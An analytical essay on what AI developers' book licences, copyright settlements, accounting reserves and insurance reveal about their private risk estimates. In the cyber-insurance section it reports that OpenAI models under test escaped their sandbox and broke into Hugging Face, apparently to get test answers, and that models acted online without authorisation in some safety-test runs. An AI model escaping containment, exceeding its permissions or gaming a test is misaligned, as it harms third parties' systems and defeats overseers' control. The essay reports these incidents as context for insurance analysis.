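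Meta returned to licensing in 2024, and its plans are unusually direct evidence of what it meant to pay for. A strategy document from June of that year proposed licensing roughly 10–20% of the text for its next model, Llama 4. Under what Meta called a "gap approach", it would license only books missing from its pirated collections, and would approach the publishers with the most missing titles. The fees would have bought access to those books, but almost no legal protection for the books Meta already had.

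Under the resulting contracts, Meta would have been paying for books it had been unable to take, while continuing the copying that had led authors to sue it. An outsider who saw a large publisher sign a licence with Meta during that lawsuit would probably have concluded, wrongly, that the fee was an attempt to reduce Meta's legal risk.

In the documents, Meta also estimated that OpenAI was paying well over $230 million a year for data from collective rights holders. If so, the News Corp deal, at about $50 million a year, would have been at most around a fifth of the total. Outsiders who study only the deals reported in the press could be missing a good part of what developers pay.

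### How Anthropic got its books

Anthropic's internal record is just as hard to reconcile with its contracts. According to Alsup's order, the company could have bought books from many places but preferred to avoid what Dario Amodei called the "legal/practice/business slog". In early 2021, co-founder Ben Mann downloaded 196,640 books he knew were pirated. Anthropic added at least five million copies from LibGen that June and at least two million from another pirate library a year later.

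Anthropic then became "not so gung ho about" training on pirated books "for legal reasons", according to an internal document. In February 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, to obtain "all the books in the world" with as little slog as possible.

Turvey sent an email or two to major publishers about licences and let the conversations lapse. Alsup thought Turvey might have reached agreements if he had continued the talks, as another large technology company soon did with one publisher. Instead, Anthropic spent many millions of dollars on millions of printed books, often second-hand. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw away the paper.

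Buying a printed book gave Anthropic a lawful copy but no permission to train a model on it, so the training still depended on fair use. The spending made sense if Anthropic expected courts to accept the training but not the piracy. In June 2025, Judge Alsup ruled that the training and the scanning were both fair use, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated books was not. Anthropic had kept its pirated copies, and it settled that part of the case before trial.

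The same arithmetic applies to buying books as to licensing them. Suppose a second-hand book cost $10 to buy and scan, and a successful claim over a pirated copy would cost $3,000, about what Anthropic later paid per book in the settlement. If the two copies were equally useful for training, a developer would save money by buying whenever it put the chance of a successful claim above 0.33%. Anthropic could therefore have had good reason to switch to printed books even if it thought a successful claim was unlikely. Its earlier decision to use pirated copies is harder to explain on these figures, unless it thought a claim was extremely unlikely or cared far more about speed than money.

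In 2024, Anthropic was roughly as relaxed about the copyright risk of training as its contracts suggested. It indemnified customers and had no news licences. As late as August 2026, media executives were saying that Anthropic believed fair use covered its use of their content, according to Ehsan. But the contracts did not show that its own staff had legal doubts about how it had obtained its books, an issue over which it eventually had to pay. The clearest sign of those doubts was a bulk order for second-hand books, which would not appear in a count of licences.

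## Copyright settlements and money set aside for lawsuits

Anthropic settled a copyright lawsuit over pirated books for $1.5 billion. For outsiders trying to infer a developer's risk estimates, a settlement like this has some advantages over an indemnity or a licence. The amount is public if a judge has to approve the settlement, and the developer agrees to pay after its lawyers have seen most of the evidence. A company's accounts could be even more useful, because American accounting rules require it to record a loss from a lawsuit once it thinks the loss is likely and can estimate the amount.

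### What a settlement shows about the defendant

A defendant should settle only if the payment, S, is no more than what it expects the lawsuit to cost. That cost is the chance of losing times the award (p × A), plus the remaining legal fees (C), plus whatever the defendant would pay to avoid the uncertainty (U). A settlement therefore implies that p × A + C + U is at least S.

Suppose a developer thinks it has a 30% chance of losing $400 million, an expected loss of $120 million. It also expects to spend $10 million on lawyers, and its board would pay $20 million to avoid the uncertainty. It should accept any settlement below $150 million. If it settles for $90 million, an outsider who somehow knew the amount at stake, the legal costs and the value the board put on avoiding uncertainty could subtract $30 million, divide by $400 million, and conclude that the developer put its chance of losing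 at 15% or more. That conclusion is correct, but the developer's actual estimate is twice as high, because it settled for $60 million less than the most it would have paid.

The plaintiffs' acceptance puts an upper limit on how much they expected to win. If they expected to win $240 million on average, they wouldn't take $90 million unless they were very averse to risk or short of money. This helps in inferring the defendant's estimate only if the defendant has seen the same evidence and reached a similar view.

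### Anthropic's settlement with authors

Three authors, including the novelist Andrea Bartz, sued Anthropic in 2024. The two sides agreed terms in August 2025, about four months before the scheduled trial. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), dated 20 July, puts the number of works at 482,460. The settlement comes to about $3,100 a work before lawyers' fees and other costs, a figure the court rounds to $3,000. By mid-April rights holders had claimed 91.3% of the works, and valid, timely opt-outs covered only 1,802. Several appeals against the approval followed, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026).

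American copyright law lets the owner of a registered work claim statutory damages without proving a loss. The usual minimum is $750 a work and the maximum is $30,000, or $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. Damages for the whole list of works could have totalled between $0.36 billion and $72 billion. The last column below uses an invented figure, $550 million, for what Anthropic would have paid to avoid legal fees and uncertainty.

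| Average award per work | Total award | Lowest chance of losing, if only the award mattered | Lowest chance, if avoiding a trial was worth $550 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $750 | $0.36 billion | Over 100% | Over 100% |
| $3,109 | $1.5 billion | 100% | 63% |
| $10,000 | $4.8 billion | 31% | 20% |
| $30,000 | $14.5 billion | 10% | 7% |
| $150,000 | $72.4 billion | 2% | 1% |

The first row is impossible. A company that was certain to lose but expected to pay only the minimum would have had no reason to pay four times that amount, unless avoiding the trial was worth more than $1.1 billion to it. Anthropic must have feared a larger award or been willing to pay a great deal for certainty.

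The other rows are much less helpful. If we assume the maximum award, Anthropic may have been 98% confident of winning, but if we assume $3,109, it would have expected to lose. Anthropic presumably had a range of awards in mind, and the top of that range matters a great deal because a 2% chance of paying the maximum has an expected cost of $1.4 billion, nearly the whole settlement.

The maximum may not have been realistic. According to the approval order, a multi-billion-dollar verdict might have run into constitutional limits on damages, and appeals could have taken years. Still, Anthropic could have feared the maximum even if it thought it unlikely. An award of $72 billion would have been more than five times the $13 billion the company announced it had raised in September 2025, at a valuation of $183 billion.

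Legal fees were probably a minor consideration. The authors' lawyers valued all their time, including expected work until February 2027, at about $27 million. Even if a trial and appeals had cost Anthropic five times that, the fees would have been 9% of the settlement. U is harder to estimate and could easily have been larger than the fees. A fast-growing company that needed to raise tens of billions of dollars had good reason to pay extra to avoid telling investors about a possible $72 billion loss. Anthropic had complained in court that the size of the class put it under heavy pressure to settle, but it was trying to overturn the class certification at the time, so it had a reason to exaggerate.

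It may be better to work backwards from the settlement to the award Anthropic expected. Anthropic's chance of losing was probably high by August 2025, though lawyers disagreed about how much Judge Alsup's June ruling had settled. Goodwin (2025) listed the pirated library copies as "not fair use", while Debevoise's *Anthropic and Meta Decisions on Fair Use* (2025) described the question as unresolved because the two sides disputed too many facts. Alsup later called the authors' case on the downloading strong but not assured of success. If Anthropic thought it had an 80% chance of losing, and we ignore fees and uncertainty, it must have expected an average award of at least $3,900 a work.

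Anthropic's behaviour fits this reading. That July it asked for an early appeal on whether judges should assess fair use by a company's "ultimate purpose", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Asks for Early Appeal of AI Training Fair Use Ruling* (2025). It would have had less reason to ask if it had expected to do well with the existing judge.

### What the $1.5 billion did and didn't buy

The settlement is weak evidence about the legal risk of training models, because Alsup had already ruled that the training was fair use and only the claim over pirated copies was heading for trial. A developer that trained on the same books but obtained them lawfully would not have faced that claim. Anthropic stated in the settlement that no part of the two pirated collections was in the training data for any model it had released commercially.

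However, Anthropic may have paid some of the money to protect Alsup's ruling on training. The authors gave up all their claims over Anthropic's past copying of the listed works, including copying for training, so they could no longer ask an appeals court to reverse that ruling. Anthropic may have valued this highly, since it relies on fair use in other cases. If so, the piracy claim accounts for less than the full $1.5 billion.

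The authors kept their claims over anything Claude produces and over Anthropic's conduct from 25 August 2025 onwards. Owners of books that weren't on the list kept all their claims. The settlement doesn't show how Anthropic values the risk of infringing outputs, which is the risk its customer indemnity mainly covers.

The authors' settlement didn't end Anthropic's copyright disputes. Music publishers had sued in October 2023 over around 500 works, and later filed a second suit accusing Anthropic of taking songs from pirate sites. They expected the second suit to be among the largest non-class-action copyright cases in American history, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO*. At $150,000 each, 500 works would cost Anthropic at most $75 million, so the piracy claims may have considerably increased its potential liability. In August 2026, a month after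 the authors' settlement received final approval, Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell filed a suit that Music Business Worldwide's *Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell sue Anthropic in multi-billion dollar lawsuit* (2026) describes as another multi-billion-dollar case.

A settlement can encourage further claims by giving other rights holders a price to aim for. If Anthropic had expected the deal to add $300 million to its later settlements, it would have been accepting a total cost of $1.8 billion, and every percentage in the third column of the table would be a fifth higher. No public evidence shows what Anthropic expected.

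Anthropic has continued to fight claims about training. In April 2026 it asked a judge to rule that training Claude on copyrighted material was fair use (Konnath 2026, *Anthropic Pushes Fair Use Defense In Music Cos.' IP Fight*). Paying to settle piracy claims while contesting training claims suggests that the company considered the piracy claims much more dangerous. That comparison is more reliable than any percentage in the table because it doesn't depend on an exact estimate of the award.

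### Settlements that come with a licence

Record companies have settled with AI music generators on different terms. Universal Music sued the music generator Udio in 2024 and settled in October 2025. Udio agreed to pay compensation and to license Universal's music for a new subscription service. It also stopped letting users download the songs they made. In November 2025, Warner Music settled with Udio and then with Suno, a larger rival. Suno agreed to replace its models with licensed ones and to restrict downloads. None of the companies published the amounts.

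Even a leaked price for one of these deals would be hard to use because, as with a data licence, an outsider would have to guess how much of it paid for the catalogue and how much for ending the lawsuit. The payment also covers past copying, which makes the split even harder to estimate.

The restrictions may be better evidence of perceived risk than the money. Stopping users from taking their songs elsewhere makes a music generator worse, and some of them will leave. Udio presumably accepted this because it thought the lawsuit threatened the whole business. But it may also have had little choice, since a small company facing Universal might settle on poor terms even with a good chance of winning, because it can't afford the litigation. Suno had other reasons to want a settlement, having just raised $250 million from investors.

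Settlements over safety harms have revealed even less about developers' risk estimates. In January 2026 Google and Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play fictional characters, agreed to settle lawsuits from several families who blamed Character.AI's chatbots for harm to teenagers, including suicides. The companies did not disclose the terms, and because the lawsuits were not class actions, there was no public hearing on whether the amount was fair. They may have feared large awards, or they may have wanted to avoid weeks of testimony about dead children, which would be a good reason to settle even a case they expected to win.

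### What accounting rules require

A settlement reveals its information late. In principle, a company's accounts could reveal it while the lawsuit is still going on.

The American standard, ASC 450-20, sorts possible losses by likelihood. A company must record a loss if it is "probable", meaning likely to occur, and the company can reasonably estimate the amount. The recorded amount is usually called a reserve, but it is an accounting entry and need not be backed by separate cash. It therefore differs from the investor money that, according to Dey, OpenAI has considered ringfencing for lawsuits. If the loss is only "reasonably possible", the company records nothing but must describe the case in the notes to its accounts and either estimate the possible loss or state that it can't. If the chance is "remote", the company generally doesn't have to disclose anything.

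The standard doesn't attach percentages to these words. Accountants often take "probable" to mean roughly 70% to 80%, so the following examples use 75%.

| What the company believes | Average loss | Recorded loss |
|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of losing $1 billion | $0.8 billion | $1 billion |
| 80% chance of losing between $0.4 billion and $3 billion, with no amount likelier than another | $1.36 billion | $0.4 billion |
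| 60% chance of losing $2 billion | $1.2 billion | Nothing |
| 2% chance of losing $72 billion | $1.44 billion | Nothing |

The second company records so little because the standard requires it to use the bottom of the range when no other figure in the range is a better estimate. The fourth company has the largest average loss but may not have to disclose it. Under international accounting rules, which many European companies follow, a company must record a loss if it is more likely than not, so the third company would have to record one.

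A reserve is the nearest thing to a published private estimate, because managers have to choose a number and auditors check it. If a developer disclosed a reserve of $400 million for a single lawsuit, an outsider could reasonably conclude that it expected to lose and to pay at least that much. The absence of a reserve would be much less informative, because the developer might think it will probably win, or it might expect to lose but have no idea how much. Reserves are close to useless as a guide to severe but unlikely losses, because the accounting rule is designed to leave them out.

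Any reserve Anthropic held for the authors' lawsuit before August 2025 would reveal its own estimate of the risk, but it was then a private company and didn't have to publish its accounts. Once it had agreed to pay $1.5 billion, the liability was the agreed sum rather than a forecast, even though Anthropic is paying it in stages.

### What companies put in their filings

Anthropic's prospectus discusses the law on training in general terms. *Anthropic's IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026) quotes its warning that the courts have not "authoritatively resolved" how copyright applies to training modern models. The company also expresses a good-faith belief that its practices are fair use. A developer could make these statements whether it put its chance of losing a major training case at 10% or at 60%. Under the US accounting rule, it would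 not have to record a loss at either figure.

Microsoft has been unusually willing to give numbers, but only as combined figures for all its legal liabilities. In its annual report for the year to June 2023, it recorded about $600 million for these liabilities and estimated that about $600 million more in losses was reasonably possible. At the time, a group of programmers was suing Microsoft, GitHub and OpenAI over the coding assistant Copilot, and the complaint put potential damages at up to $9 billion. Microsoft's estimate evidently included nothing close to that amount. Microsoft may have considered such a loss remote or decided that it couldn't estimate one, and the combined figure doesn't show which.

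Google's parent, Alphabet, gives exact amounts for some cases, such as the European Commission's antitrust fines, where a regulator has already set the sum. For much of its other litigation, it says it can't estimate the possible loss. Meta has been less specific in its annual reports, stating that where it gives no figure for a case, the loss either can't be estimated or isn't large enough to matter on its own, though several such losses might matter together. An author suing Meta can't tell from this whether the company considers the case unpredictable or trivial.

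This vagueness is deliberate, because publishing a reserve can help the plaintiffs. Suppose a developer privately expects to pay $800 million over a lawsuit that the plaintiffs would settle for $300 million. If it publishes an $800 million reserve, the plaintiffs will ask for at least that much, so the disclosure could cost the developer $500 million. The plaintiffs' lawyers might also try to use the reserve in court as an admission.

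Auditors ask a company's outside lawyers about pending cases. These lawyers have the best information, but a detailed answer might give the other side access to their confidential advice. Since 1975, the American Bar Association has therefore advised lawyers to predict an outcome for auditors only when an unfavourable result is clearly probable or clearly remote. Most major AI copyright cases fall between the two.

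In 2008, and again in 2010, the body that sets American accounting standards proposed that companies disclose more about their lawsuits, including more figures. Companies and their lawyers objected that this would mainly benefit plaintiffs, and the body dropped the project in 2012. The objection makes sense only if plaintiffs could learn something from companies' private figures that they couldn't work out from the public record.

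## The insurance developers hold and the cover insurers refuse

A developer that expects to lose lawsuits can set aside money for them or pay an insurer to take on part of the loss. In October 2025 OpenAI reportedly had at most $300 million of insurance against new AI risks, when it had raised about $60 billion from investors. The size of a policy depends on both how much cover the company wants and how much insurers will sell. For AI developers, either amount can be small whatever the company believes about its models, so OpenAI could have been very worried and still had little cover.

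### Why a large company buys insurance

A family insures its house because a fire could ruin the family financially. Shareholders in a large company have less to fear from that company's losses, since most of them own shares in many others. Insurers charge more than they expect to pay in claims, to cover their staff and make a profit. A company that buys insurance therefore loses money on average by doing so, and needs some other reason to insure.

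In 1982 the economists David Mayers and Clifford Smith set out several such reasons. Insurance makes bankruptcy less likely, and bankruptcy itself is expensive because the company has to pay lawyers and starts to lose customers. Insurers handle claims every day, so they may do it more cheaply than the company could. Employees and suppliers, who can't spread their risks as shareholders can, may accept less money from a company that is unlikely to fail.

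Suppose two developers each think they have a 3% chance a year of facing a $300 million claim, which is an average loss of $9 million a year. An insurer offers to cover the whole claim for $15 million a year. The smaller developer has $350 million in the bank, and paying the claim out of that money would drive away customers and cost it another $400 million in business. Insurance saves it an average of $12 million a year in lost business, which is more than the $6 million difference between the premium and its average claim, so it buys the policy. The larger developer has $60 billion and could pay the claim without disruption, so it doesn't buy. It would buy at this price only if it thought the claim was at least 5% likely, or if someone else insisted.

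Other companies often insist that a business carry insurance. CSIS gives the example of oil tankers, which nearly all major oil ports turn away unless they are insured against spills and collisions. A tanker's owner buys the policy to get into port, however likely the owner thinks a spill is. Business customers routinely make similar demands of their suppliers, so a developer may hold some of its cover only to win contracts.

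Anthropic now resembles the larger developer in the example. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculated from the prospectus that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion in cash. A $300 million policy would protect about 0.2% of that cash. Mowshowitz also put Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, about six times its cash. A company in that position depends on continued growth and could be more fragile than its bank balance suggests. It might well want insurance against a very large loss, but a policy of a few hundred million dollars wouldn't help much.

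### What outsiders know about developers' policies

According to Dey, people familiar with OpenAI's policy told the Financial Times that the company had used the insurance broker Aon to arrange up to $300 million of cover for "emerging AI risks". Another person told the newspaper that the figure was significantly lower. All of them agreed that the cover fell far short of what OpenAI would need if it lost the multibillion-dollar lawsuits against it.

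Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) compared OpenAI's $300 million of cover with the $60 billion the company had raised. The cover equals 0.5% of that amount. CSIS was still using the $300 million figure in September 2026, and nobody seems to have published a newer one. Companies usually renew this kind of insurance every year, so OpenAI's current policy could be quite different.

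Comparing the policy with OpenAI's existing lawsuits, as most reports did, may also be misleading. Liability policies commonly exclude lawsuits that began before the policy did, because insurers don't want to take on losses that are already under way. If OpenAI bought its AI cover after The New York Times sued it in 2023, the policy might pay nothing towards that case, and any insurance for it would have to come from an older policy that the reports don't mention.

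Anthropic's prospectus has less detail about its policies but more about their limits. Nolan quotes its warning that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might have enough capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Capacity is the money insurers are willing to put at risk. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports that the warning also mentioned insurers' expertise. An insurer could lack the money or the knowledge to cover a catastrophe without thinking that one was likely, so the passage doesn't show how likely Anthropic or its insurers think one is.

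According to Sellers, the prospectus also disclosed that insurance had not fully paid for the $1.5 billion copyright settlement. This wording suggests that insurers paid some of it, though the share isn't public. Liability insurance is often "claims-made", meaning that the policy in force when a claim arrives pays for it. Authors sued Anthropic in 2024, when it was a much smaller company, so the payment may reflect how much cover it thought it needed then. Insurers also commonly exclude deliberate wrongdoing, and Anthropic had downloaded books that its co-founder knew were pirated. A small payment could reflect either a low policy limit or a dispute about what the policy covered.

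The prospectus also reports rising costs for directors' and officers' insurance. The actual figures would be valuable, because the price of this insurance helped to predict first-year returns among newly listed companies in Boyer's Canadian research. Without those figures, the increase is easy to explain by the listing itself. A 20% fall in share price costs shareholders $100 billion at a company worth $500 billion, compared with $200 million at one worth $1 billion, and shareholders are more likely to sue over the larger loss. Anthropic's shares were also volatile from the start, rising from an offering price of $83 to $111.50 in the first trade, according to InsiderPrint's *Anthropic Goes Public. Now Its Safety Promise Goes on Trial* (2026).

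Still, this policy might eventually provide useful evidence about safety risk. If a model caused a serious accident, the developer's share price could fall and shareholders could sue its directors for playing down the danger. An insurer that covers such lawsuits therefore has to consider the risk of an accident. Some insurers want to exclude AI from directors' and officers' policies, but an AI developer would have little reason to buy a policy with that exclusion, since almost everything it does involves AI.

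### What a premium would show

Suppose a developer pays $15 million a year for a policy with a $300 million limit. The rate on line (premium divided by limit) is then 5%. If 40% of the premium covers the insurer's expenses and profit, the other $9 million is for claims. An insurer that expects any claim to use up the whole policy must put the chance of one at about 3% a year, because 3% of $300 million is $9 million.

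The result changes a good deal with the assumptions.

| Assumptions | Rate on line | Implied chance of a claim each year |
|---|---|---|
| $15 million premium, $300 million limit, 40% for expenses and profit | 5% | 3% |
| As above, but 60% for expenses and profit | 5% | 2% |
| As in the first row, but a typical claim uses half the limit | 5% | 6% |
| As in the first row, but the premium is $30 million | 10% | 6% |
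| As in the first row, but the limit is $100 million | 15% | 9% |

The last row shows why the dispute over OpenAI's limit matters. If the $300 million figure was too high, as one person said, and the limit was only $100 million, the same premium would imply three times the risk. Outsiders can't do this calculation for OpenAI because nobody has published the premium, and the disputed limit is only one of several numbers they need. For Anthropic, they have neither the premium nor the limit.

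They would also need to know how much of a loss the developer pays before the insurance starts. If the developer pays the first $200 million, the 3% is the chance of a loss of at least $500 million, and smaller losses could be much more common.

A full set of insurance prices could help outsiders separate the probability of a claim from its size, which the break-even calculation for an indemnity can't do. Large companies often buy insurance in layers, with different insurers covering successive parts of the same loss. Suppose the first $100 million of cover costs $8 million, the next $100 million costs $4.5 million and the last $100 million costs $2.5 million. The total is still $15 million, but the rates are 8%, 4.5% and 2.5%. If 60% of each premium is available for claims, the insurers expect to pay out an average of 4.8% of the lowest layer each year and 1.5% of the highest. This would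 indicate that they considered losses large enough to reach the top layer quite plausible. If the top layer had cost only $200,000, they would apparently have been expecting smaller claims.

These figures are all the insurer's estimates. If the developer has plenty of cash and still pays a 5% rate, it may think a full loss is more likely than the insurer does, or it may just have a cautious board or a customer that requires the policy.

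### When a company insures itself

OpenAI has considered setting up a captive, an insurance company owned by the business it insures. CSIS reports that Anthropic has explored one too. Neither appears to have announced that it went ahead.

Suppose a developer pays its captive $100 million a year. After five years, the captive has $500 million, ignoring interest and costs. If someone then wins a $400 million claim, the captive pays it, but the developer is $400 million poorer because it owns the captive. The arrangement sets aside money for claims but doesn't pass the loss to anyone else. CSIS compares it to a partition within the company's balance sheet. The captive can pass on part of the risk by buying reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. If a reinsurer agreed to cover everything above $300 million, it would pay $100 million of the claim.

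A developer might set up a captive because it is worried about lawsuits and can't buy enough insurance, but saving money could also be reason enough. Captives are common among large companies, including those with no special reason to worry. Naik (2026), in *AI Data Centers Are on Track to Fuel 'Explosive' Growth*, counts more than 6,000 of them, which write about $240 billion in premiums a year. Oil and gas companies pioneered the idea about five decades ago to cover spills. The company can invest the premiums until it needs them. The credit-rating firm AM Best says the roughly 150 American captives it rates saved more than $8 billion over five years, or about $11 million a year each.

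An outsider would also need to know what the captive insures. Michael Serricchio of the broker Marsh told Naik to expect "explosive growth" in captives for AI data centres, which are often too large for ordinary insurers and stand on cheap land at risk of tornadoes or floods. Marsh earns fees from captives, so it has an interest in this forecast. If the forecast is right, many AI companies will soon have captives because of the size and location of their data centres, and owning one would be almost no evidence of what a company thinks of its models.

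The premium a developer pays its own captive insurer would be much better evidence. Regulators and tax authorities generally expect a captive to charge a price it can justify, so someone has to estimate how often the developer will face claims and how large they will be. That calculation would be close to a written private risk estimate, without the bargaining that affects an outside insurer's price. Captives rarely publish such calculations, and OpenAI and Anthropic would have the same reason to keep them private as they do for their legal reserves.

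### What the exclusions cover

While OpenAI was looking for insurance, several large insurers were asking American state regulators for permission to stop covering AI. They included AIG, W. R. Berkley, Great American, Chubb, Travelers and Berkshire Hathaway. CSIS counted more than 60 property and casualty insurers that filed for AI exclusions in 2026. It cites a report by The Information that state regulators had approved more than 80% of such requests.

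W. R. Berkley's wording is especially broad, excluding claims that involve "any actual or alleged use" of AI, including products that incorporate it. Suppose a customer slips on a wet floor in a shop and alleges that the shop used AI to schedule its cleaners. The shop's insurer might try to refuse the claim even if the scheduling software had nothing to do with the accident or contained no AI. An exclusion this broad can hardly come from a detailed estimate of how dangerous AI is, since it treats a spam filter the same way as an autonomous agent.

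Many insurers don't write their own exclusions. Verisk, a data company whose Insurance Services Office publishes standard policy wording, introduced forms in 2025 that exclude generative AI from commercial general liability policies. The forms took effect in January 2026. An insurer that adopts them may be copying a template, as a small developer does when it copies a competitor's indemnity. Hundreds of identical exclusions would then reflect one decision by Verisk more than hundreds of separate judgements about AI.

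Insurers also do not always exclude a risk when they have permission to. AIG told regulators that claims from generative AI would "likely increase over time", but it says it has no current plans to use its exclusion. It seems to have wanted the option in case claims rose. In September, Rosanes (2026) reported in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* that most insurers' policies still did not mention AI. A claim under such a policy might succeed because nothing excludes it, or the insurer might dispute it because nobody had AI in mind when drafting the policy.

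The Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, adapted a table from Aon that compares 14 kinds of AI risk with eight common types of business policy. Of the 112 combinations, 13 have cover available, nine have limited cover and 90 (80%) have none. CSIS calls the table a map of what insurers don't cover, but the 80% figure greatly exaggerates the gap, because a company needs only one of its policies to pay for a given loss. If each of the 14 risks had full cover under exactly one type of policy, 98 of the 112 combinations would still have none. The table does include some risks that none of the eight types of policy covers, and these are a real gap.

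*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions, using insurers' public statements. It concludes that the market is sorting AI risks by type more than it is expanding or retreating. For example, some insurers advertise cover for a model whose performance gets worse over time, while others advertise help after a deepfake fraud. The paper relies partly on marketing material and warns that a policy's terms may not provide the benefits advertised.

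Nearly all these exclusions concern businesses that use AI. A developer such as OpenAI negotiates its own policy through a broker, so a standard form for shops and law firms doesn't directly determine what cover it can buy. But the form does suggest how comfortable the same insurers would be with a much larger AI risk.

### Cyber insurance after the agent incidents

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed that an intruder had spent much of four days inside its systems. Five days later OpenAI acknowledged that the intruder was one of its own models. OpenAI had been testing its models' hacking skills with safety restrictions switched off. The models escaped the sealed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. In August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI and Anthropic models had acted on the live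 internet without authorisation in 10 of 122 safety-test runs.

Verisk confirmed on 10 July that it was drafting exclusions for AI agents, before either company had disclosed the break-in. That timing doesn't quite fit CSIS's description of the new exclusions as the insurance market's response. Insurers were evidently already worried about agents. The incidents may have made them more eager to use the new forms, but it is too early to know how many will.

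Existing cyber policies may also unintentionally exclude agents. A review with input from about 700 corporate security chiefs advised companies to check how their policies define a "user". If a user has to be an employee or a contractor, the policy might not pay when the company's own agent goes wrong. In a July report co-written with researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a specialist in AI insurance, estimated that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents was in policies that neither mention them nor charge for them. AIUC stands to gain from this conclusion, because companies that doubt their old policies may buy one of its own. If the estimate is roughly right, though, most current cyber premiums contain no information about the risk from agents.

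The incidents gave insurers some idea of how often AI models misbehave in tests, but very little idea of what a real incident would cost, since none of them caused substantial harm. Insurers also assumed in their risk models that a ransomware gang had to pay for a skilled team, which used to limit how many companies it could attack. If an AI agent can do the work for almost nothing, past claims will be a poor guide to future ones.

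Insurers also can't examine some of the most capable models. Anthropic, for example, restricted access to its Mythos model because of its hacking ability. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded that restrictions like this, together with tests that the best models already pass, leave insurers to "price uncertainty rather than risk". A developer's safety precaution can therefore make insurance harder to buy, though one would normally expect it to make insurance easier to buy if insurers charged according to danger.

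### Insurers that sell AI cover

Some insurers do cover AI, usually where they can measure how well it works. Since 2018, Munich Re has sold a product called aiSure, which pays customers if their AI system performs worse than an agreed target, such as a maximum error rate. In one case, Munich Re evaluated an AI tool for screening mortgages and then insured it. Suppose a lender's tool wrongly approves 2% of applications in testing and the policy pays if that rises above 4%. Munich Re can estimate the chance of this from thousands of past decisions, without needing a view on AI in general.

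Other policies cover a wider range of losses but have low limits. Armilla insures against false or inaccurate output and breaches of regulations, up to $25 million per customer. AIUC, whose customers include the voice-generation company ElevenLabs, offers up to $50 million, which would have paid for only about 3% of Anthropic's copyright settlement. The insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its product lines in June 2026.

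Since October 2024, AXA XL has insured companies that develop or deploy their own generative models. It doesn't cover businesses that only use a service such as ChatGPT, even though building a model sounds riskier than using one. CSIS explains that the insurer can inspect the data and tests of a company that controls its own model, while a ChatGPT user can't provide either. The exclusion therefore may not reflect which activity the insurer considers more dangerous.

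Excluding AI from an ordinary policy can be a step towards selling AI insurance. Cyber insurance developed as insurers took computer-related losses out of general policies and sold separate cover for them, although the new market needed about 20 years to mature. In a Geneva Association survey of 600 people who buy insurance for companies, more than two thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for explicit generative AI cover. An insurer that excludes AI from a $100,000 policy and sells the cover back for another 10% collects $10,000 more from the same customer than if it had included AI at no extra charge. It might do this without having changed its estimate of the risk.

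### Why an insurer might refuse a developer

An insurer might refuse to cover a developer because it estimates that the risk is high, because it has no usable estimate, or because it fears many losses at once. Only a high estimate would be direct evidence that the developer's models are dangerous.

In theory, an insurer with a high estimate of the risk should offer a policy at a high price. Suppose it sees a 30% chance of a $300 million loss, so it expects to pay $90 million. If 40% of the premium goes to expenses and profit, it has to charge $150 million. A developer that puts the chance at 10% will probably turn the policy down, and outsiders may hear only that the developer couldn't get insurance.

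There are reasons for a high estimate. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* mentions insurers' fear of "nuclear verdicts", meaning enormous awards against young technology companies. The total number of American lawsuits involving generative AI rose nearly elevenfold between 2021 and 2025, according to figures CSIS takes from Testudo, another AI insurance specialist. But that total started from a very small base, and it doesn't show how many of the lawsuits will succeed.

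An insurer with no usable estimate of the risk has reason to worry that it may win business only because it made the biggest mistake. Two competent underwriters might put the same developer's yearly chance of a $300 million loss at 0.5% and 10%. With the same allowance for expenses, they would charge $2.5 million and $50 million, and the developer would choose the cheaper policy. Economists call this problem the winner's curse, and a sensible insurer might respond by charging much more or by not bidding. The danger is greater if the developer knows more than the insurers do, because it can tell which quotes are too low.

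The size of past losses is no easier to estimate. CSIS lists cases ranging from C$812, which Air Canada had to pay after its chatbot misled a passenger, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement, so an average would mean very little. In 2025 the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers in the Lloyd's of London market, surveyed 144 people in that market about AI and acknowledged that most of the answers reflected opinions rather than data.

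Insurers' fear of many losses at once has more to do with how many people use a model than with how likely it is to fail. Kevin Kalinich of Aon told the Financial Times that insurers couldn't afford a mistake by an AI provider that caused 1,000 or 10,000 losses. Leung and colleagues consider simultaneous losses the only new problem in insuring AI.

Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses for $1 million each, and each has a 1% chance of a claim every year. If their failures are unrelated, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year and almost never more than 140. But if all 10,000 use the same model and one flaw would affect them all, the insurer will pay nothing in most years and $10 billion in the year the flaw appears. It needs to keep that $10 billion available every year. The table leaves out ordinary expenses and assumes that keeping money available costs 5% of the amount each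 year, because investors want a return on it.

| | Unrelated failures, 1% chance each | Shared flaw, 1% chance | Shared flaw, 0.1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average claims per year | $100 million | $100 million | $10 million |
| Money the insurer needs available | $140 million | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Yearly cost of keeping it available | $7 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Total premiums needed | $107 million | $600 million | $510 million |

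Making the model ten times safer reduces the total premium by only 15%. At these prices, most customers would go without cover, and an insurer might not offer it. The same insurer could cover businesses that used 10,000 different models, even if each model was more likely to fail.

This also affects what cover the developer can buy. If an insurer already covers thousands of businesses that rely on ChatGPT, a serious flaw would lead to claims from them and OpenAI at the same time. The insurer may limit OpenAI's policy because of its commitments to those businesses. If so, a low policy limit partly reflects the product's popularity.

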